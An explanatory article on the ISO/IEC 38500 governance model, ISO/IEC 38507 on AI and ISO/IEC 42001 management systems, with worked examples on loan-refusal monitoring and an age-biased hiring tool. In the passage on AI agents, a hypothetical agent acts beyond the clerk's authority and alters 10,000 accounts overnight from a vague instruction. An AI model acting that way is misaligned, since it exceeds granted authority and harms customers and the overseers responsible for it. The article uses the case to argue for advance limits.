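# The Evaluate–Direct–Monitor model of ISO/IEC 38500 and the board's governance of AI

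## What does ISO/IEC 38500 ask a governing body to do?

ISO/IEC 38500 is an international standard for governing bodies on how to govern their organisation's use of information technology (IT). A governing body is the person or group accountable for the whole organisation, such as a company's board of directors. The standard centres on a loop of three tasks, known as the EDM model: evaluate the use of IT, direct it, and monitor the results. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard, and their joint subcommittee on IT service management and IT governance, SC 40, writes it. The current text is the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Governance of IT for the organization* (2024). It applies to organisations of any size, public or private, and a 2022 companion standard, ISO/IEC 38507, extends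 it to artificial intelligence.

ISO/IEC 38500 is a guidance standard: it lists things an organisation "should" do and leaves the organisation to decide how. No organisation can obtain accredited certification against it. Certification is for requirements standards, which list things an organisation "shall" do so that an auditor can check them one by one. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40, the subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC 38500, also maintains a requirements standard, ISO/IEC 20000-1 on IT service management. According to the *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (2025), organisations held 3,670 certificates for ISO/IEC 20000-1, covering 6,652 sites, in the 2023 count. There is no comparable figure for ISO/IEC 38500. Many national standards bodies adopt SC 40's standards, but the subcommittee finds it harder to establish who uses them.

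The lack of detail is deliberate. ISO/IEC 38500:2024 explains in clause 5.1 that a principles-based standard can describe the outcomes of good governance without prescribing the methods or structures that produce them. A small charity and a large bank can therefore use the same 21-page document. The drawback is that both can claim to follow the standard while doing very different things.

### Governance and management

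The EDM model depends on separating governance from management. The governing body sets the organisation's purpose and limits, oversees the organisation and is accountable for it. Managers pursue the organisation's objectives within the authority the governing body grants them.

For example, suppose a retailer with 4,000 staff runs its payroll on a system whose supplier will end support in eighteen months. The finance director proposes to the board that the company move to a cloud service.

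- The board decides whether to replace the system at all, how much cost and disruption it will accept, whether an outside company may hold employees' bank details, which executive is responsible, and what counts as success (say, that everyone receives the right pay on the right day, including in the first month).
- Managers decide which supplier to use, how to transfer the records, how long to run the two systems side by side and how to train the payroll clerks.
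- Progress and cost reports come back to the board, along with counts of wrong payments, news of any serious breach of tax or data protection law, and any choice that would cross a limit the board has set. If the cheapest supplier wants to store the data in a country that the board has ruled out, managers cannot settle that alone.

The standard separates governance from management by role, so the division doesn't always match the organisation chart. Clause 6.1 of the 2024 edition allows for one person holding both roles, as the owner of a small firm usually does, but advises keeping the roles separate even then. Managers can also set strategies and policies if the governing body has delegated that authority to them (clause 3.1, note 2). The governing body is accountable for everything, but people practise governance at many levels below it. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40 called clarity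 about the difference between governance and management a "specific challenge", including among standards committees.

### Evaluate, direct, monitor

Under clause 6.2.2 of the 2024 edition, the governing body evaluates by examining and judging the current and future use of IT. Management gives the board plans, proposals and arrangements for internal or external supply. The board weighs these against the pressures on the organisation, such as technological change, regulation, economic and social trends, politics and the legitimate expectations of stakeholders. It also considers the objectives of both the proposal and the organisation. The payroll proposal might fully meet its own aim of cheaper pay runs and still be a poor choice, because the retailer plans to buy a foreign chain next year and the new service cannot handle foreign payrolls. The standard advises governing bodies to evaluate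 continually as circumstances change, so the board should keep evaluating a project after approving it. The board judges whether a proposal should go ahead, stop or be improved, and bases its directions on that judgement.

Under clause 6.2.3, the board directs by assigning responsibility and having strategies and policies prepared and put into effect. Strategies set the direction for investment in IT and what IT should achieve, and policies establish acceptable behaviour. The board need not draft either itself. For the payroll project, it might name the finance director as the responsible executive, set a spending ceiling, issue a policy on staff data and order monthly reports. It should require management to provide timely information, comply with its directions and conform to the standard's principles. If the board sees an unaddressed need, it can call for a proposal, which it then evaluates.

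Directing also provides the basis for monitoring. Under clause 7.2.6, the governing body states clearly what performance it expects, so that both it and management can measure against those expectations. A board that has only approved "a modern payroll system" has not specified any performance to measure the system against.

Under clause 6.2.4, the board should use suitable measurement systems to check that IT performs in line with the strategies, above all with the business objectives. It should also check that IT complies with law, regulation, contracts and the organisation's own working practices. Management provides routine progress figures, and the board occasionally reviews overall achievement (clause 3.8, note 1). The board should hear of significant breaches and patterns of breaches (clause 5.5.2), because repeated small failures can matter more than a single large one.

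Clause 3.8 of the 2024 edition defines "monitor" as "review as a basis for appropriate decisions and adjustments". A board that merely notes a report does little to meet that definition. If the third month's figures show the new system underpaying night-shift workers, the board has to work out whether the plan was wrong or managers carried it out badly. In doing so, the board is evaluating again, and it may then give a new direction, such as delaying the move for the remaining stores until the supplier has corrected the fault.

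The standard covers all this in about a page and leaves each governing body to set its own meeting schedule, list of reports and threshold at which managers must alert the board. How well the loop works depends heavily on those choices.

### Delegation and accountability

A board can delegate responsibility for particular aspects of IT to management, but clause 6.1 of the 2024 edition states that accountability for the use of IT "remains with the governing body and cannot be delegated". Responsibility here means the duty to get something done, and accountability means the duty to answer for how it turns out. For example, a board that delegates a payroll project to the finance director must still answer for it if staff go unpaid.

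The governing body remains accountable whatever the implementation strategy, even when a contract moves the work to a supplier (clause 5.6.2). ISO/IEC 38500 therefore treats oversight of sourcing arrangements as a possible key governance issue (clause 5.5.2).

Under the accountability principle in clause 5.6.1, the governing body answers to the organisation as a whole and also holds to account the people to whom it delegates. A board that delegates without requiring reports remains answerable for events it cannot see, so whenever it delegates authority, it also needs to require reports on how that authority is used.

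### From AS 8015 to the 2024 edition

The model comes from Australia. In 2005, Standards Australia published AS 8015, a standard on the corporate governance of information and communication technology that already contained the three tasks and six principles. ISO and IEC turned it into the first edition of ISO/IEC 38500 in 2008, revised the text in 2015 and made much larger changes in February 2024. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2026), numbered AS/NZS ISO/IEC 38500:2026, is an identical adoption of the 2024 text for Australia and New Zealand.

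| Edition | Principles | Tasks | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Six: responsibility, strategy, acquisition, performance, conformance, human behaviour | Evaluate, direct, monitor | None |
| 2015 | The same six | Evaluate, direct, monitor | In a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 38502 |
| 2024 | Eleven, from ISO 37000 | Engage stakeholders, evaluate, direct, monitor | Six elements: direction, capability, policy, delegation, performance, accountability |

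The eleven principles come from ISO 37000, a 2021 guidance standard on governing organisations in general. Purpose comes first, and boards should interpret the others in light of it. Four more are "foundational": value generation, strategy, oversight and accountability. The remaining six are "enabling": stakeholder engagement, leadership, data and decisions, risk governance, social responsibility, and viability and performance over time. ISO/IEC 38500 reproduces each general principle, then adds its implications for IT and the outcomes to expect. Under risk governance, for example, the governing body should stay aware of strategic or critical IT risks and make sure there is a sound process for managing them. One expected outcome is that the organisation has defined how much IT risk it is prepared to accept.

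Only "strategy" keeps its old name, but most of the content under the other five headings remains. Conformance now falls largely under oversight, human behaviour is covered in the passages on culture and leadership, and acquisition is split between investment and sourcing. The old list was closer to a checklist for an IT decision, and a board that arranged its papers around the six headings will have to rearrange them. In return, boards gain a single set of principles for IT and everything else they govern.

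The added task, engaging stakeholders, is in clause 6.2.1. The organisation should identify and consult people with an interest in its use of IT, both inside the organisation (users, employees, developers) and outside it (customers, suppliers, governments). It should also state its commitments on IT and data clearly, and promptly tell those concerned when it breaches them. For the retailer, this would mean asking shift workers and store managers about the payroll change before approving it, and telling staff quickly if their bank details leak. The board's evaluation already included stakeholder expectations, but finding out what they are is now a separate task.

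The framework in clause 7 covers the arrangements through which the board and management work together. Its six elements are iterative, and an organisation need not take them in order.

- **Direction** is the board's statement of what IT is for, which it reviews as circumstances change.
- **Capability** is what the organisation can do with IT and what it still needs. For each capability, such as paying staff, somebody should be able to state what it does, why the organisation uses it and how it operates. The organisation need not own the systems involved.
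- **Policy** puts the board's decisions in writing, including its risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk that the organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Policies exist at every level, down to rules that a computer applies automatically.
- **Delegation** settles who may do what. New tools can upset it by giving their users more power than their role allows, as when a payroll system lets one clerk change every salary in the company at once.
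- **Performance** covers expectations and measurement. Where automation can alter outcomes very quickly, the usual reporting intervals may be too long, and clause 7.2.6 suggests automatic alerts to a person before a limit is passed.
- **Accountability** requires policies that reflect what stakeholders expect, people who understand and follow them, and reports on whether they do. Audits can add further assurance.

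### COBIT and the companion documents

Many IT managers and auditors will know the three tasks from COBIT, the IT governance framework of the professional association ISACA. COBIT puts its governance objectives in a domain called Evaluate, Direct and Monitor and its management objectives in other domains. ISACA also has a formal liaison with SC 40, which lets it nominate experts to work on the standards and propose changes to drafts.

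SC 40 is updating the documents related to ISO/IEC 38500 to match the 2024 edition. It has split the 2015 implementation guide, ISO/IEC TS 38501, into two parts. ISO/IEC published Part 2 on 25 August 2026 as *Information technology — Governance of IT implementation guidance* (2026), and the 2015 guide is now withdrawn. Part 1, which covers the general approach, had reached the final draft stage by July 2026.

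Part 2 partly makes up for the lack of certification. In the final draft, which ISO/IEC put to a vote between March and May 2026, an organisation asks three questions about each of the eleven principles: whether the governance tasks are in place, whether there is evidence that people perform them successfully, and whether the outcomes follow. It answers each question on a scale of unknown, not applied, somewhat applied, largely applied and fully applied, once for the present and once for the state it wants to reach. In the annex's sample answers for "purpose", a board might assess whether projects using emerging technology fit the organisation's values, and evidence might include clauses on the use of IT and data in contracts with customers and suppliers. The ratings are qualitative and the organisation chooses its own criteria, so a board can use them to track its progress but hardly to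 compare itself with another company.

ISO/IEC 38502 deals with the boundary between governance and management. The current version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Governance of IT — Framework and model* (2017), is a technical report, which ranks below an International Standard, and the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 38500 includes an updated version of its framework. On 27 July 2026, ISO and IEC registered a proposal for a successor that would be an International Standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Governance of IT — Model and Framework* (2026). It would give guidance on how governance and management work and relate to each other. ISO (2026) listed the proposal as entering the ballot stage on 31 July, with a target date of 23 October. At that stage it was still a proposal for a project, with no draft for boards to use.

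## What changes when the technology being governed is AI?

ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (April 2022), applies the model to AI. SC 40 wrote it jointly with SC 42, the AI subcommittee. It offers guidance to governing bodies, and the OECD's entry on it (2026) in an international database of AI policies lists it as active and non-binding.

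The standard covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it, including a company that only rents a chatbot. Clause 3.1.1 defines "use of AI" as developing or applying an AI system in any part of its life cycle to meet the organisation's objectives, and the introduction extends this to dealings with suppliers.

Choosing a particular AI system is a management decision under clause 4.2. The governing body's job is to learn enough about AI in general to guide that choice, to weigh the intended use against its risk appetite, and to be willing to change or abandon a project. Clause 4.2 also covers the risks of not using AI. Competitors may gain from AI that the organisation has declined to use, and AI can lower some existing risks, for example by helping security guards spot rare anomalies.

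### Three differences from other IT

Clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 38507 lists three differences between AI and other IT that matter for governance: AI can automate decisions, it solves problems by learning from data, and it can adapt as its surroundings change. Each mainly complicates a different one of the board's tasks, though the standard itself does not match them to tasks.

Automated decisions mainly make the "direct" task harder. A credit model may advise an underwriter, or it may refuse applicants on its own. Changing a setting can be enough to move it from advising to refusing, which gives a machine authority that the board may have meant only for people. Clause 5.1 calls this boundary between presenting options and acting on them "a major consideration for the governing body". A board therefore has to direct which systems the company may use and which decisions each system may make alone.

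Proposals for AI systems that learn from data are harder for a board to evaluate. In a conventional payroll program, people write the rules and an auditor can read them. A machine-learning system derives its rules from past examples and usually produces a probability, such as a 97% chance that a part fails the quality requirements (clause 5.2.1). Someone still has to choose the probability at which the factory scraps a part, weighing the waste of good parts against the risk that bad ones reach customers. The board can learn little about any of this from a specification, so it needs test results on cases like the company's own and an account of where the training data came from.

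An AI system that adapts during use may not behave in June as it did when managers tested it in January, which undermines monitoring. Clause 4.2 warns of a growing gap between how fast learning systems change and how fast the human controls on them operate. A model that does not adapt can also go wrong when its users change or the supplier replaces it with a new version. Clause 7.2.7 of ISO/IEC 38500:2024 adds that adaptation can make existing assurance methods unsuitable, and that an organisation may need several methods where similar inputs lead to different outcomes.

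### Answering for decisions made through AI

A board cannot delegate accountability, and this rule applies unchanged to AI. Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 38507, members of the governing body are accountable for decisions made throughout the organisation, including those made through AI, and for the adequacy of the controls around those decisions. They should take responsibility "rather than attributing responsibility to the AI system itself".

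The same clause warns against anthropomorphism, which means unduly attributing human qualities, such as judging or moralising, to an AI system. Directors who say a system "misjudged" an applicant can easily come to treat the refusal as the system's error, when the company chose to let software refuse people and chose how closely to check it. Board members can face penalties or removal if poor diligence, training or oversight allowed harm. They are accountable from purchase through to decommissioning, when somebody must decide what happens to the data and knowledge held in the system.

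Delegating to a machine also calls for more precise instructions. Clause 4.2 gives the example of "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", which is clear enough for a colleague but too vague for an AI system to carry out correctly. The colleague knows details that the instruction leaves out, such as which holidays the speaker means, which customers qualify, whether interest keeps running and whom to ask if a case looks odd.

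The example is partly outdated, because a current language model would probably not stall at such an instruction. It would fill the gaps with plausible guesses and proceed, and a wrong guess about which customers qualify could go unnoticed until the repayments failed to arrive. An instruction to an AI system therefore needs to state the dates, the eligible accounts, how to treat interest, and which cases must go to a person.

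### The four practices and the policies beneath them

Clause 4.3 lists four governance practices that a board should review, and if necessary strengthen, when the organisation uses AI. These practices partly overlap with the three tasks in the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 38500.

| Practice | What it involves | Closest EDM task |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Policy, strategy, resources, codes of ethics and statements of values | Direct |
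| Oversight | Assessing the value of AI and its fit with risk appetite; assurance that monitoring and measurement work | Monitor, with some evaluate |
| Evaluation | Judging internal and external factors, threats, opportunities, past decisions and the governance arrangements themselves | Evaluate |
| Reporting | Showing stakeholders that the accountable people govern AI effectively | None in 2015; engage stakeholders in 2024 |

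"Reporting" here means reports from the organisation to its stakeholders. The progress reports that managers send up to the board belong to oversight.

A board also needs the capacity to do this work. Clause 4.3 suggests improving members' AI skills, updating the monitoring criteria, making sure somebody represents staff interests, and strengthening subcommittees on risk, audit or ethics. It also suggests reviewing the use of AI more often, but does not set an interval.

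Clause 6 covers policies. The free preview of the standard ends in clause 5.2.1, so the headings below come from the contents page, and most of the detail comes from *Governance of AI by organisations*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The summary does not go clause by clause, so the match between its details and the headings is approximate.

- Governance oversight of AI (6.2): policies identify who is accountable, individually and collectively, in a chain of responsibility suited to the use.
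- Governance of decision-making (6.3): people oversee the system sufficiently, and those who use it have training and know how to raise concerns.
- Governance of data use (6.4): the organisation checks in advance that data are available, suitable, good enough and plentiful enough, looks for bias, and protects sensitive data.
- Culture and values (6.5): people stay involved so that they can correct the system, possibly with an ethics review board to supervise its effects. AI can also expose bias in human decisions.
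- Compliance (6.6): the organisation meets its legal duties and any voluntary commitments it has adopted, since clause 3.2.4 counts both as compliance obligations.
- Risk (6.7): the board sets its risk appetite, and the organisation identifies sources of risk and applies controls. New sources include unwanted bias, cyber-threats and a lack of AI expertise.

According to CMS, how much oversight a system needs depends on its intended use, the type of AI, the expected benefit, the new risks and the stage of implementation. A board should spend more time on a tool that refuses loans than on one that sorts office post.

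### Two standards that are out of step

ISO/IEC 38507 cites the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 38500 by date, and under clause 2 only that edition applies. A board that follows the citation will therefore find the older principles and tasks. The difference is mostly an inconvenient change in vocabulary, because the Evaluate–Direct–Monitor loop and the rule on accountability are the same in both editions.

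The current edition, ISO/IEC 38500:2024, cites the 2022 AI standard on making sure that automated decisions are reasonable and justified (clause 4.1.3). It also cites clause 6.2 of that standard on tools that give users more power than their role allows (clause 7.2.5). It goes further than the AI standard on automatic alerts. Clause 7.2.6 gives AI as one of the reasons for having them, and advises organisations to monitor some systems against the board's limits as well as management's.

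### A worked example: the lender

A hypothetical lender's AI system decides 50,000 loan applications a quarter. Wrongful refusals, where the lender's own rules would have approved the applicant, normally make up 3% of all decisions. Just after a board meeting, the rate rises to 5%, perhaps because a new group of customers has begun to apply.

If the board looks at the figures only once a quarter, it learns of the problem after 1,000 extra wrongful refusals (50,000 × (5% − 3%)).

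Suppose that underwriters re-check a random 500 decisions each week, and that 23 or more wrongful refusals in the sample set off an alarm. The number of errors in the sample follows a binomial distribution with a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the sample size and *p* is the error rate.

- In a normal week the average is 500 × 3% = 15 errors, with a standard deviation of 3.8. Chance alone produces 23 or more in about 3% of weeks, or roughly three false alarms in two years.
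- After the rise the average is 500 × 5% = 25 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The sample then contains 23 or more in about 70% of weeks.
- The lender decides 50,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 3,850 applications a week, so the fault causes about 77 extra wrongful refusals a week. The alarm takes 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 weeks on average, by which time there have been about 110.

There is less than a 1% chance that four weekly checks in a row will all miss the fault. At ten minutes a file, the checks take about 83 hours a week, which is full-time work for two underwriters.

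Moving the alarm changes the balance between speed and false alarms:

| Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms in normal weeks | Chance of catching the rise each week | Average extra refusals before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 87% | 90 |
| 23 | 3% | 70% | 110 |
| 26 | 0.6% | 45% | 170 |

The choice between these rows cannot be calculated, because it depends on how the company weighs harm to applicants against needless stoppages. This is a question of risk appetite, so the board should decide it. The board might direct that a 5% rate must almost never last more than a month, and that false alarms should be rare enough for staff to take each one seriously. The chief risk officer then works out the sample size and the figure of 23, and the board approves the result.

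When the alarm sounds, the head of lending acts without waiting for the board. Underwriters take over all refusals while analysts look for the cause, and the lender reopens the affected applications. If the analysts confirm the rise, the chair of the risk committee hears about it within two working days. A false alarm goes into the quarterly report, along with the weekly counts, the causes found and the number of applicants the lender reconsidered. The board can then evaluate whether to keep the system, restrict it or change the limit.

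The scheme can miss a sharp rise in errors that affects only a small group. Suppose one group makes up 4% of applicants and its rate of wrongful refusals jumps from 3% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to about 3.7%, and the alarm sounds in roughly one week in six. A board that cares about such a group has to ask for separate figures on it and a larger sample of its members, because a sample of 500 decisions includes only about 20 of them.

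### Is guidance from 2022 too general and too slow for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing the steps itself and using tools such as email, databases or payment software. Businesses did not ordinarily use such agents when ISO and IEC published the AI standard.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, find ISO/IEC 38507 too general. They accept that its principles on accountability and risk are useful, but object that it does not prescribe any technical properties that an AI system must have. In their view this matters most where several agents interact, because periodic outside oversight cannot keep up and the system has to enforce the rules as it runs. They propose a central control layer that checks each action against machine-readable policies,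 keeps tamper-evident records and lets authorised people override critical decisions. They note that ISO recognises the gap and has begun work on standards for multi-agent systems.

The complaint about speed rests on how quickly agents are improving. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's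 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot the horizon doubled every four months. At that pace it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly board meetings and eightfold in a year. A board that reviews its AI policy annually would be governing agents very different from those it had in mind when it approved the policy.

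A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they can finish a lot of work before anyone checks it. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and the horizon reflects a 50% success rate, which is far below what a lender needs. Agents do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America notes that METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. A high score on METR's tasks is therefore a poor substitute for testing an agent on the company's own work.

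The main reply to both complaints is that the model never gave the board daily control. The board sets limits and decides which alerts must reach it, and managers run the system within those limits. On this view, managers would use the control layer that Kang and colleagues propose to carry out the board's directions. Kang and colleagues designed the layer to be compatible with ISO/IEC 38507. Clause 7.2.4 of ISO/IEC 38500:2024 already allows for policies that directly configure and manage IT systems.

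Suppose the invented lender's collections clerks may each postpone one customer's repayment at a time, and the company gives them an agent with access to every account. A clerk types the instruction about deferring repayments until after the holidays, and the agent applies it broadly and changes 10,000 accounts overnight. The clerk never had authority to do that, and a weekly sample would find the error only after the agent had finished. A limit set in advance would have prevented it. The board would direct that no agent may alter many accounts without a manager's approval, managers would set the number at 50, and engineers would build the cap into the agent's access rights.

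The reply is weaker for irreversible actions. The lender can reopen a wrongful refusal, but it may never recover a payment sent to the wrong person. Sampling and alarms suit errors that the company can correct afterwards, but irreversible actions need a block or human approval beforehand. Neither standard lists such actions or provides a test of whether a limit is tight enough, so a board could adopt a sensible-sounding policy on agents that prevents very few of them.

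The pace of change is still a problem for evaluation also, because a limit that suited last year's agent may not suit its replacement. The 2024 edition's advice to evaluate continually as circumstances change (clause 6.2.2) helps only if somebody decides which changes require a new evaluation. A board could require one whenever managers install a new model, give an agent access to another system or let it act without approval, whether or not a meeting is due.

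## How does the board's work connect to an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001?

ISO/IEC 42001:2023, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and controls an organisation uses to manage its AI. It is intended for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. Managers run the system under the board. The board supplies some of its inputs and needs much of its output, but the organisation itself has to build most of the connection between the two.

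| | ISO/IEC 38500:2024 | ISO/IEC 38507:2022 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main addressee | Governing body | Governing body | The organisation, with leadership duties for top management |
| Requirements or guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Requirements |
| Accredited certification | No | No | Yes |
| Subject | Use of IT | Use of AI | The management system for AI |

### What the standard requires

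The text is identical in national adoptions such as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4, context: the organisation works out its role in relation to its AI systems, who has an interest in them, and what the management system will cover.
- Clause 5, leadership: top management sets an AI policy, provides resources and assigns responsibilities.
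- Clause 6, planning: the organisation sets objectives and risk criteria, assesses risks and chooses controls.
- Clause 7, support: it finds competent people, tells staff about the policy and keeps records.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes come up.
- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it measures results and audits itself, and top management reviews the whole system.
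- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes this as the plan-do-check-act cycle, which ISO also uses in its standards on quality and information security. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the cycle but does not name it. Roughly, clauses 4 to 6 cover planning, 7 and 8 cover doing the work, 9 covers checking it, and 10 covers acting on the findings, after which the organisation plans again.

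Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. Dhiman counts one objective per group, although the life-cycle group has two. The controls are short. For example, A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while an AI system is in use, and A.3.3 requires a way for people to report concerns. Organisations don't have to use all 38. Under clause 6.1.3, they compare their own controls with the list and justify each inclusion and omission in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls.

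The standard requires two kinds of assessment. In an AI risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the organisation identifies risks that could affect its AI objectives, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the result with its risk criteria. An AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) covers only the consequences for individuals and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment. A separate impact assessment is useful because a hiring tool that passes over good applicants may do them serious harm while barely affecting the company.

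### Where the board appears in the text

In a company with a board, top management under ISO/IEC 42001 normally means the chief executive and other senior executives. Clause 3.3 defines top management as whoever "directs and controls an organization at the highest level", which could include a board of directors if read alone. But clause 3.22 (reproduced in CEN's European draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*) defines the governing body separately, and a note adds that some organisations, particularly small ones, will not have a governing body separate from top management. If the management system covers only one division, top management means the people who run that division (clause 3.3, note 2), who may be some way below the board.

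Outside its definitions, ISO/IEC 42001 uses the term "governing body" only in Annex B, not in clauses 4 to 10. B.2.3 advises that the governing body's policies should inform the AI policy. It also refers readers to ISO/IEC 38507, as do the notes on AI policies in clause 5.2 and on risk appetite in clause 6.1.1. None of these passages is a requirement.

A company could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without its board hearing anything about AI, because the standard's reporting lines all end with managers. Performance reports go to top management (clause 5.3), audit results go to "relevant managers" (clause 9.2.2), and "designated management" accepts whatever risk remains after treatment (clause 6.1.3).

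ISO/IEC 38500:2024 describes the connection from the board's side, but only in general terms. Under clause 6.3, managers use a management system to set policies, objectives and processes within the board's direction. According to clause 7.2.7, relevant management system standards can significantly mature how an organisation manages performance and compliance. That clause does not name ISO/IEC 42001, which had come out two months earlier.

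### How direction goes down and results come back

Suppose the retailer from the payroll example wants an AI tool to shortlist applicants for shop jobs. The board's loop and the managers' cycle would connect as follows.

1. The board directs. It allows AI to shortlist applicants, and states that it will not accept a tool that puts older people at a marked disadvantage.
2. Top management writes this into the AI policy (clause 5.2). B.2.2 advises that the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take should inform that policy.
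3. Managers set objectives (clause 6.2) and risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks (clause 6.1.1). Nobody can test for "a marked disadvantage", so the head of recruitment proposes a number: the tool must shortlist applicants aged 50 or over at no less than 90% of the rate for younger ones. The board confirms that this is what it meant.
4. Managers assess the tool, choose controls and put them into operation (clauses 6.1 and 8).
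5. Managers measure the results and arrange internal audits (clauses 9.1 and 9.2). Top management then reviews the system, including trends in failures, measurements and audit results (clause 9.3).
6. The board receives the main results of that review. It monitors by comparing them with its direction, and evaluates whether the direction is still right. Any new direction goes back to step 2.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the management work in steps 2 to 5, while steps 1 and 6 come from the board's own standards. None of these standards requires the board to confirm the number in step 3, even though choosing it is a decision about risk appetite, as it was with the lender's alarm.

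The company can make step 6 harder to skip by requiring reports to the board in its own rules. Clause 7.4 leaves the company to decide what to communicate about the management system, when and to whom. Internal audits must check whether the system meets the company's own requirements as well as the standard's (clause 9.2.1), so a missing board report would become an audit finding.

### A hiring tool that disadvantages older applicants

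Before launch, the retailer's recruitment team carries out an impact assessment. B.5.4 advises considering the protection needs of particular groups, such as elderly persons and workers. The team runs the tool on 6,000 past applications.

| Age of applicants | Applications | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 4,800 | 1,440 | 30% |
| 50 or over | 1,200 | 216 | 18% |

The older group's rate is 18 ÷ 30 = 60% of the younger group's, far below the 90% limit. At the younger group's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 360 older applicants, 144 more than it did. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the gap is 12 percentage points and its standard error is about 1.4. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)), where *p* is the overall rate of 27.6% and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes.

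The groups might still differ in some way that matters for the job, such as willingness to work weekends. The team compares applicants with similar experience and availability, and most of the gap remains. The tool turns out to mark people down for having left education long ago. The head of recruitment postpones the launch and has the supplier remove that factor. These are management decisions, and the board can read about them in its regular report.

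On a second run the tool shortlists 29% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones, a ratio of 86%. Managers can keep repairing the tool or abandon it without asking anyone. But the Christmas hiring season is close, and some of them want to launch at 86%. That would relax a limit the board has confirmed, so the board should decide. It should take legal advice, because its risk appetite cannot make unlawful age discrimination lawful. Under ISO/IEC 42001 alone, a designated manager could accept the remaining risk and still meet the standard's documentation requirements.

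The board could set rules like these in advance:

| Finding | What managers decide | What goes to the board |
|---|---|---|
| A repair before launch brings the tool within the limit | Whether to launch | A line in the regular report |
| The tool is still outside the limit and managers want to use it | Nothing until the board has ruled | The decision, before launch |
| A tool already in use has disadvantaged applicants | To stop it, reopen applications and find the cause | Immediate notice, then the decision whether to resume |
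| The same fault turns up in a tool for promotions | How to repair each tool | Notice of a pattern, and a fresh look at the policy on AI in staffing |

The last two rows combine clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers dealing with failures and looking for similar ones, with clause 5.5.2 of ISO/IEC 38500:2024, which advises on reporting breaches to the board. Organisations can write the rules down when they follow B.5.2, since it advises them to specify how they will use an impact assessment, including whether it can trigger reviews and approvals.

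Clause 8.4 requires the retailer to repeat the impact assessment after launch, at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. It does not clearly require a new one if the mix of applicants shifts on its own, although clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur. The retailer would do better to check the ratio every month.

### What does a certificate tell a board?

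A company can have an independent certification body audit its AI management system. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. In July 2025 ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems. Its rules cover how long an audit should take, follow-up audits, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

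An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a management system meets the requirements within a stated scope, which can be narrow. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate that covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A customer's board learns nothing from that certificate about any other AWS service.

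A certificate also does not show that a particular model is safe. Sartoretto (2025) explains in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for Canada's accreditation body, that the standard requires policy, roles and risk controls instead of assessing a single tool. An auditor at the retailer would look for evidence that the team had assessed the hiring tool and treated the risks it found, but would not have to run the tool on 6,000 applications again.

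The certificate is even weaker evidence that the board's risk appetite was sound. Dhiman points out that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. If the retailer had set its limit at 50% instead of 90%, the first version of the tool would have passed, and the management system might still have earned a certificate. The standard sets no minimum ratio, but an auditor could object if the limit conflicted with legal requirements, because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable ones (clause 5.2).

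Certification also does not replace compliance with the law, as Dhiman stresses in comparing the standard with the EU's AI Act. CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, but adoption alone does not make a certificate proof of legal compliance.

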